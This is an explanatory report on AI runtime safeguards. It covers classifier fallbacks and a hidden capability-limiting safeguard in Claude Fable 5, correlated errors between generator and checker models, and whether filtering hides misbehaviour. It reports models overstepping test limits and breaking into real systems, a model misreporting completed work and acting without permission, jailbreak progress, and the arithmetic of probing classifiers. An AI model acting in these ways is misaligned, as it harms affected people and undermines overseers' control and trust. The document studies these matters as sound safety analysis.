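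The rate by subject ranged from 26% for mental health to 89% for cancer, though some subjects had fewer than 20 questions. Only one of the 55 questions about diagnosis or treatment went to Opus. The study can't show that the wording caused the blocks, because questions with different words also asked about different things. Testing that would require submitting the same question in different words.

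The study sampled questions in alphabetical order, which groups them by their opening words, so it included too many questions about prognosis and too few definitions. When Adiniaev and colleagues reweighted the results to match the full set, the rate rose only from 47.5% to 48.8%.

Anthropic's figure of under 5% covers sessions of every kind, including much work unrelated to biology, so this result doesn't contradict it. The researchers didn't record what Opus did with the rerouted questions, so the result doesn't show how many would have gone unanswered. They also didn't have anyone independently judge whether each question was harmless, so 48.6% is a rerouting rate and not an exact rate of false rejection. Still, few of the questions they quote could plausibly help anyone make a weapon.

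For comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 95 of the 500 questions, and only 25 of those were among the 243 that Fable 5 rerouted, so the two systems evidently apply very different criteria.

### Why Anthropic started broad

Anthropic expected its classifiers to block many harmless requests to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

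In biology, the classifier initially blocked almost everything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two main reasons. First, harmful and beneficial work can look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Second, Anthropic considered missing a harmful request far worse than blocking a harmless one, because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon.

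The second reason is that a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. Fallback makes it easier to defend releasing sooner with a less precise classifier, because a person whose harmless question is flagged usually still gets an answer, though not the best one available.

On August 7, Anthropic announced a new version of the classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained it on new examples. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology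 research.

If the 85% reduction applied equally to the 243 rerouted health questions, about 36 of the 500 (7%) would still go to Opus. This is a guess, because Adiniaev and colleagues tested only the June version. The announcement says that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but doesn't say how often it misses them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from a more lenient boundary.

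The cybersecurity classifier, by contrast, had become stricter. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. It returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

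### Safeguards that users could not see

One of Fable 5's original safeguards gave no notice. It applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as work on large-scale training systems or the design of AI chips. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might not take similar precautions. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

News accounts differ on how it worked. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that these requests went to a less capable model, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* also describes quiet rerouting. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) instead describes deliberately weakened answers from Fable itself.

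Goldman's account is correct. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) quotes the original system card: "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model". Instead, Anthropic planned to limit the model's effectiveness by changing the prompt, adjusting its internal activations, or adding a small set of specially trained weights. Rerouting to Opus later replaced this approach, and the revised system card confirms that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

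Anthropic announced the change on June 10, the day after the launch, and revised the system card on June 11. Requests in this category would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. According to the company, a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden one can cover a narrower area, which allows a faster launch with very few false rejections. Anthropic called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

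The argument about probing has some force. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request has a 2% chance of getting past a classifier. Someone who sees every block can try 50 versions and has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. If the system always returns an answer, that person has to work out which answers are weaker than they should be. This makes probing harder but doesn't prevent it, because a well-equipped competitor could run the code it received and compare it with code from another model.

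Honest users are less likely to make that comparison. A researcher whose request triggers the safeguard by mistake might get poor training code, see a new method fail, and blame the method. A visible refusal would delay the researcher without creating this risk of a false result. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. He accepted Anthropic's right to restrict the model but asked why it didn't use a visible classifier for AI research too.

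Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while denying it to others, which would increase the imbalance of power. This objection still applies if the safeguard is made visible.

Hidden safeguards are also hard to audit. Adiniaev and colleagues could count rerouted questions only because a notice appeared. With a silent safeguard, outsiders can't easily check a promise that false rejections will be very rare, and users can't report mistakes they don't notice.

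Anthropic warned that users might at first see more false rejections with the visible safeguard while the company refined its new classifiers. By September, about three months later, it listed this category among those with the lowest false rejection rates, based on its own measurements.

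## Errors that checker and generator share

A service that uses a second model to judge an answer, or to take over after a block, relies on the two models making different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. A *shared blind spot* is an error that the checker misses for the same reason the generator made it. For example, both models may have learned the same wrong date from similar web pages.

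### The chance that two models err together

Suppose two models answer the same questions and are wrong at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. The chance that both are wrong on a given question is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two models' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both models fail on exactly the same questions.

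If each model has an error rate of 5%, both are wrong on 0.25% of questions when $r = 0$ and on about 2.6% when $r = 0.5$. At $r = 0.5$, the second model is wrong on more than half of the questions that the first gets wrong, although it is wrong on only 5% overall.

When the error rates differ, the correlation between the generator's and checker's errors can be moderate even if the checker is wrong on every question the generator gets wrong. For example, if the generator is wrong on 5% of questions and the checker is wrong on those and another 15%, the correlation $r$ is only 0.46.

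Two models that are both wrong can still give different answers. A checker that answers the question itself and compares the results accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. On multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, it accepts one wrong answer in 60 if errors are independent and spread evenly over those options. At $r = 0.5$, if both models choose the same wrong option in 60% of joint errors, it accepts almost a third of wrong answers. The formula for one check then gives a failure rate among released answers of 1.7%, compared with 0.09% in the independent case.

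### Programs that failed together

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it was run on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the least reliable failed on less than 1% of the inputs.

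If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, a figure implied by the paper's test statistic. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. Versions from different universities also shared failures.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but not at the program's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees.

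About half of the faults involved more than one version. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem mislead almost everyone. Another possible explanation is that testing removes the individual mistakes and leaves the common ones. Training and input filters could have the same effect on the failures that reach a model's output check.

Advocates of N-version programming disputed Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original paper had noted that the result came from one program and did not make N-version programming useless. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish that versions fail independently at the very low failure rates that safety-critical software needs.

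*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification, 23 models, five agent tools and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed on 429 of a million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115.

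Changing the language or the tool did not reliably make programs fail on different inputs. Of the 146 pairs written in different languages where both programs had some failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was a geometry mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger.

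Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But the single-program average drops to about 173 without one program that had 10,469 failures. No group of three failed on more than 419 inputs, and the groups that failed at all averaged 416. Voting thus removed the unusual mistakes but apparently left the common one whenever two of the three programs contained it.

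Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered more ground, with 224 programming problems and 12 models. They measured how much of the gain expected under independence voting actually delivers:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{\text{actual gain from voting}}{\text{gain if failures were independent}}$$

Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, an effectiveness of 0.44. When all the programs came from one model, effectiveness fell below 0.3. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming language or prompt.

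### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in ordinary questions. They used the recorded answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For the multiple-choice questions, they counted how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

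When two models on the Helm leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's larger leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. One pair of models from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

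Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 percentage points more overlap, compared with 2.2 points for sharing a company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company had the stronger association, at 6.6 points compared with 1.4 for accuracy.

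Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key and graded the other models against it. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The method also lowered the scores of models more accurate than the judge. An operator who uses a strong model to audit a weaker generator can therefore expect to underestimate the failure rate.

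The overlap can be even greater in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a majority vote rejects that answer when the other models agree on a wrong one.

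Shared training text is only one possible reason that models appear to make the same error. A badly written question can mislead every model in the same way, and a mistake in the answer key makes correct models look as if they share an error.

### Judges that favour similar models

Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore devised a measure of similarity called CAPA, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

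$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For questions with $m$ options and average probabilities $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ on the correct one, it is

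$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

If two models each give the correct option an average probability of 80% on four-option questions, their chance agreement is $0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653$. If they actually agree 75% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is $0.097/0.347$, or 0.28. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions. The judges saw no reference answers. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity.

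Much of the correlation between similarity and the judge's score reflects real accuracy, since better models tend to be both more accurate and more similar to a good judge. With accuracy held constant, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of those from a larger, more accurate Llama model. Judges' leniency towards their own output thus seems to extend, more weakly, to the output of similar models. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

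These experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, but a study from autumn 2026 found a similar overlap between very different kinds of judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two *decision models*, which return probabilities for a fixed list of verdicts and write no text, with ordinary language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All the models judged the same material against written criteria.

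Three language models judged the 84 cases in which a decision model called Jev was most confidently wrong on graded criteria. They repeated Jev's wrong verdict in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, they repeated the wrong verdict in 86.5% of cases, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive models from the same developers repeated Jev's errors almost as often, in 94.8% of cases.

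Some of these "errors" may be differences of opinion. Several people had rated 72 of them, and these raters disagreed with one another on 62. The criteria may also have left out conventions that the raters knew. Still, the overlap limited how much combining the judges could help. Cascades that sent a decision model's uncertain cases to one of the three language models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds tuned on the test data, and their main benefit was lower cost.

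### How many voters a panel is worth

A panel of $n$ models with an average error correlation of $r$ provides about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent models. The formula comes from averaging. The average of $n$ independent errors has $1/n$ of the variance of a single error. With correlation, it has $(1+(n-1)r)/n$, which is what a smaller number of independent errors would give. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, so at $r = 0.5$ no panel is ever worth more than two independent models. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions that the result is an exact ratio of variances only if all the models' errors have the same variance.

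In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% predicted for independent judges. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

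Four other 2026 studies give similar numbers. *SynthAVE* used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops, and *RoPoLL* had 13 judges rate written answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* asked small models for rough estimates of quantities. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known.

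| Material | Number | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentence pairs | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Checking product labels | 21 model and prompt combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Rating written answers | 13 models | 0.49 to 0.71 | 1.9 to 1.4 |
| Estimating quantities, one model | 30 draws | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Estimating quantities, different models | 30 draws | 0.59 | 1.7 |
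| Forecasting events | 3 models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

At the forecasting correlation of 0.77, five models would count as only about 1.2 independent models. The correlation probably overstates how much the models' weaknesses overlap, though. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two forecasters who give every coin toss a probability of about 50% therefore have almost perfectly correlated errors, because the same outcomes determine both sets of errors, even though neither forecaster has a blind spot. But chance can't explain all of the models' error, since human forecasts on the same website had only about half the average squared error.

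### What a second model still catches

Direct tests show that consulting a second model helps, although the preceding results suggest it should be nearly pointless. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) first estimated the limit of consistency checks by training a neural network to make the best possible use of the agreement among ten answers from one model. Existing methods performed nearly as well as this network, so any large improvement needed new information.

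They got it from a second model, using a procedure with two stages:

1. Draw ten answers from the generator and measure how much they disagree.
2. If they disagree very little, accept the answer. If they disagree a lot, reject it.
3. In between, draw ten answers from a second model and accept the generator's answer only if the two sets mostly agree.

Using Llama-3-70B as the second model raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.1 on three sets of factual questions. Even a weaker second model gave better results than the consistency check alone.

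Getting 95% of the benefit still required calling the second model on 72% to 86.5% of the questions, so consulting it selectively saved only a modest amount of computation. If a 70-billion-parameter model checks a 7-billion-parameter one on 80% of questions, this adds about eight times the computation of the original consistency check. The procedure also misses wrong answers that the generator repeats every time, because they pass the first stage and never reach the second model.

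Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, avoid this gap by having the second model read every answer. It doesn't write anything. The software just records the probability it would have given to each of the generator's $T$ tokens and calculates its *perplexity*, a measure of surprise:

$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_v(y_t)\right)$$

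Here $p_v(y_t)$ is the second model's probability for token $t$, given the question and the answer so far. If that model gives each of an answer's four tokens a probability of 90%, the perplexity is 1.1. If it gives the last token, say a wrong year, only 1%, the perplexity rises to 3.4.

On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own uncertainty. Second models of similar size from different developers matched much larger ones on this test, but a more capable second model helped on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

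The measure works only if the second model doesn't share the mistake. In one test on MMLU, when only the generator was wrong, average perplexity was nine times as high as in all other cases. But when Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA with a supporting text, the measure had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.85. The two models were almost equally accurate on those questions and evidently had similar gaps in their knowledge.

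The second model's task also matters. Asking it whether the answer was correct gave AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.60. Having it answer the question itself and comparing the two answers gave 0.76 to 0.90, but took more compute. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites evidence that language models tend to conform to answers they are shown, small models most of all. This is a good reason to have a checker answer the question before it is shown the draft.

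The evidence from longer work is less clear. In Song's experiment with planted errors, one fresh review by the generator plus one by another developer's model found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by the generator found 42.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, and a cheap outside model did no better than the generator. The gain may therefore come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from its independence.

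### How both findings can hold

The effective number describes an average or a vote, in which a second opinion has to outweigh the first to change the result, but a checker only has to disagree with the generator.

Suppose a generator and a checker each answer 10% of questions wrong, with an error correlation of 0.6. They count as only 1.25 independent voters, and both are wrong on 6.4% of questions. But the checker is right on another 3.6% that the generator gets wrong, so withholding answers when the two disagree catches at least 36% of the generator's errors and blocks only 4% of its correct answers. The error rate among released answers falls from 10% to at most 6.9%, or to 4.3% if the models give the same wrong answer in 60% of their joint errors.

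A third model of the same kind adds much less, because the remaining errors are those the first two agreed on. Kohli's panel of nine judges reached 90% of its effective size with five.

The studies also cover different errors. Gorbett and Jana measured detection across all of the generator's answers, while Rao and Callison-Burch concentrated on its most confident errors, which a second model repeated most often. A second model can therefore catch a useful share of all errors but miss most of the confident ones.

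### Differences that matter more than the vendor

Changing the prompt does little to make errors independent, and changing the model does somewhat more. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Switching to another vendor's model can still help a lot when a fault is peculiar to one model, as with Whisper's invented text. But the new model will often repeat mistakes that come from common web text or hard questions.

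A different checking method can help if it examines something different. *Theoria* (2026) describes a checker that tests whether each step of a solution is an acceptable rewriting of the one before, and compares it with two language models that judged each solution as a whole. At least one of the three checkers erred on fifteen problems, but all three erred on only two. Requiring both the step-by-step checker and one of the judges to accept a solution raised precision to 95% or 96%, although the pair then accepted fewer than half of the cases. These results rest on small numbers. The decision models in Rao and Callison-Burch's study also worked differently from ordinary judges, but they read the same criteria and text, which may be why they made the same mistakes.

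Giving the checker new information addresses the problem more directly. The Colombian law study concludes that improving reliability requires better models or *grounding* (tying answers to sources), not consensus. A checker that reads the relevant statute doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. Similarly, replacing SelfCheckGPT's extra samples with the opening of the real Wikipedia article improved its scores. The document has to be correct and relevant, though. If the generator and checker both rely on the same outdated page, retrieval introduces a new error that they share.

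Tests and tools can settle a question without relying on a model's opinion. A calculator doesn't repeat a model's arithmetic mistake, and a program either passes a test or fails it. But a test can reveal an error only if its input triggers that error. If 419 inputs in a million trigger the circle error, 200 random tests have only an 8% chance of including one. A single test with three points in a long, flat triangle and a radius between those of the two circles would always expose it. If the generator writes its own tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into them.

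The generator's activations are another source of information, and Anthropic's probe and text classifiers made partly different errors. But that result concerned harmful requests, so it doesn't show that a probe can detect errors that the generator makes with high confidence.

Testing checkers on the generator's own mistakes can also change which one looks best. Suppose checker A accepts 5% of the wrong answers in a public test set and checker B accepts 15%, so A looks better. If A accepts 60% of the generator's own wrong answers and B accepts 30%, B will let through half as many errors in use.

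## Whether filtering hides misbehaviour or helps to repair it

A filter that blocks most of a model's bad answers can also make a faulty model look sound. Critics of runtime checking make this argument in four steps:

1. A filter changes what reaches the user but leaves the generator as it was.
2. The visible failure rate falls.
3. Developers and users judge the model by the failures they see.
4. Nobody repairs the cause, so the failures return wherever the filter is absent.

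### One model with and without its filters

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share weights, illustrate the first step. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception and expected similar results for Fable 5.

The classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, in a test where no one tried to get around them. But the skill is still in the weights, and someone who got past the classifiers could use it. According to the launch post, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

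Anthropic deliberately left the skill in Mythos 5. Finding a hole in a program takes the same ability whether the aim is to close it or to exploit it, and Anthropic gave the model to organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Training the ability out would have taken it away from them too. When the concern is misuse, the problem is what some users want, so there may be nothing in the model to repair.

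A defect is different because it benefits nobody. No user wanted Whisper to invent speaker names, and its developers removed this behaviour with further training. Filtering the output makes sense while the developer looks for the cause of such a defect, or if nobody knows how to fix the defect.

One model can have both problems. It can have hacking skills that some customers need and also a tendency to ignore the limits of its task, which no customer needs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

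The usual classifiers might not have stopped those actions, since they are designed to stop people from misusing the model. If they had, the tendency would have appeared in ordinary use only as blocked outputs, and Anthropic would have had to examine those to learn about it.

### Blocked outputs as a measurement

Suppose a faulty update raises the share of bad drafts from 0.1% to 1%, and a filter catches 95% of them.

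| Per million drafts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Bad drafts displayed | 50 | 500 |
| Bad drafts blocked | 950 | 9,500 |

Displayed failures also rise tenfold, from about 0.005% to 0.05%, but they are still so rare that a reviewer who read 1,000 displayed answers after the update would have a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong. Over the same traffic, the filter would block nine or ten bad drafts, compared with about one before. The filter therefore hides the change from anyone who looks only at displayed answers, but a developer who counts the blocks gets an early warning.

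The count of rejected outputs is most useful when it is broken down by possible cause. During Anthropic's server faults of 2025, a rule that rejected English answers containing stray Thai characters and counted the rejections for each type of server would have pointed to the TPU servers.

A real checker also blocks some good drafts, which makes the change look smaller. With $b$, $a_g$ and $a_b$ as before, the share of drafts blocked is

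$$B = b\,(1-a_b) + (1-b)(1-a_g)$$

If the checker wrongly rejects 0.5% of good drafts, $B$ rises only from 0.59% to 1.45% in the example, less than two and a half times. An operator who knows both acceptance rates can work back to the share of bad drafts:

$$b = \frac{B-(1-a_g)}{a_g-a_b}$$

This recovers the original 0.1% and 1%. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

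When failures are rare, the estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the operator believed that the false-rejection rate was 0.4% when it was actually 0.5%, the formula would put the first figure at 0.2%, double the true value. Reading a random sample of the blocked drafts is safer. In the example, 16% of the sampled drafts would be truly bad before the update and 66% after it.

The number of blocks can also change when the generator hasn't. The 85% drop in Fable 5's biology fallbacks came from Anthropic's retrained classifier, so on a chart of blocks the model would have appeared to improve sharply even though it was unchanged. A wave of attackers would raise the number and make the same model look worse. To tell these causes apart, an operator can run the old checker alongside the new one for a while without acting on the old one's results, and send the same set of requests through the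 system every day.

The number of blocked answers leaves out the failures that the checker accepts. If an update causes a kind of error the checker can't detect, that number stays the same while users see more bad answers. The operator therefore also has to sample the answers that users see.

Using filtering to help repair misbehaviour depends on keeping the rejected drafts. A loop that resamples until a draft passes and stores only the final answer discards the evidence needed for that repair. A useful record contains the request, every draft, the checker's score, and the versions of both the generating and checking models.

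Keeping such records reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and find false rejections. Its staff can study a customer's blocked answer, but Anthropic promises not to train new Claude models on this data.

### When the filter and the record fail together

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and chat with its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

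The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so there was no sudden change in a count to alert anyone. Anthropic's February 2026 risk assessment had not considered these platforms. The company has since revised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic still had the full transcripts, so it could check them afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations with a possible harmful use. They did not read the millions of transcripts that Sonnet 5 passed, so the finding depends on that model's false-acceptance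 rate.

Stored transcripts also helped with a separate set of incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without the released models' cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes three rounds of searching:

- A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents.
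- In August 2026, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January.
- A cascade then covered about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that it flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

These cases support the critics' fourth step. Developers routinely run models in testing, in training and on internal tools without the filters that customers get, and a tendency that the filters would have contained can do damage there. Anthropic has since widened its monitoring of internal use. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, and it has asked outside testers to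 commit to a set of safety practices.

Extending the filters in this way leaves fewer places without them, but it doesn't remove the model's tendency to misbehave. The record can help developers remove it, because it shows what the model did and in what circumstances.

### What METR concluded about the safeguards

People outside a company can't count blocked outputs unless the company shares that data, so the third step of the argument is often true for them. They have to rely on visible failures and the company's reports. The evaluation group METR had somewhat better access when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026.

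According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. If a model did have it, Anthropic's precautions would, by the report's estimate, be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say METR's best guess is that the risk was indeed low. But they attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's monitoring also looked weaker to them in some examples withheld from the public version than it had in the public evidence.

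If METR is right, something other than the safeguards did the most to keep the risk low, and that protection will weaken as models become more capable. METR's judgement concerns catastrophes caused by the model's own aims, so it is little evidence of how well filters block requests for weapons or catch wrong answers. The review was also fairly light, as Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote but made no redactions.

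### Grok: a screen and a repair

In July 2025, xAI added a filter and still went on to look for the cause of the misbehaviour. This is some evidence against the idea that filters discourage repair by giving companies less reason to look for the cause.

On July 8 of that year, its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler on the social network X. The same day, the company said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). In a longer excerpt from the statement, published by the German broadcaster DW, xAI also said that X's users helped it identify problems and update the model. It is unknown how xAI screened the posts, and the company did not answer a question about it, according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025).

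Three days later, xAI published its diagnosis, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. An update on the night of July 7 had accidentally added old instructions to the text that Grok receives with each request, and they were active for 16 hours. Staff removed and varied parts of the instructions to see which ones caused the behaviour. They identified three passages, which contained instructions to not fear offending people, to reflect the tone of the post being answered, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together these led Grok to repeat whatever views it found in a thread. xAI deleted the old instructions, restructured the system and published its new prompt.

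A screen alone would have left those instructions in place. It might have stopped the praise for Hitler, but Grok would still have echoed users' opinions on subjects that no hate-speech filter covers. But a screen that counted the posts it blocked, installed before the update, would probably have shown a jump within hours.

Repairing a model often takes longer than patching it. In the same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 tended to look up Elon Musk's opinions before it answered sensitive questions. xAI first changed the prompt and said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder (2025). A temporary measure like this amounts to hiding the fault only if the developer never makes the promised repair.

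### GPT-6.1 Astra: no release

In September 2026, OpenAI instead cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said it would focus on making future models safer.

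False claims about completed work and unauthorised actions are both hard to filter. "I ran the tests and they passed" is an acceptable sentence, and a checker can detect that it is false only by comparing it with a full record of the model's actions. Stopping an unauthorised step requires knowing what the user authorised, which the user may never have spelled out. Both faults also affect the work itself, so blocking the bad output leaves the task undone.

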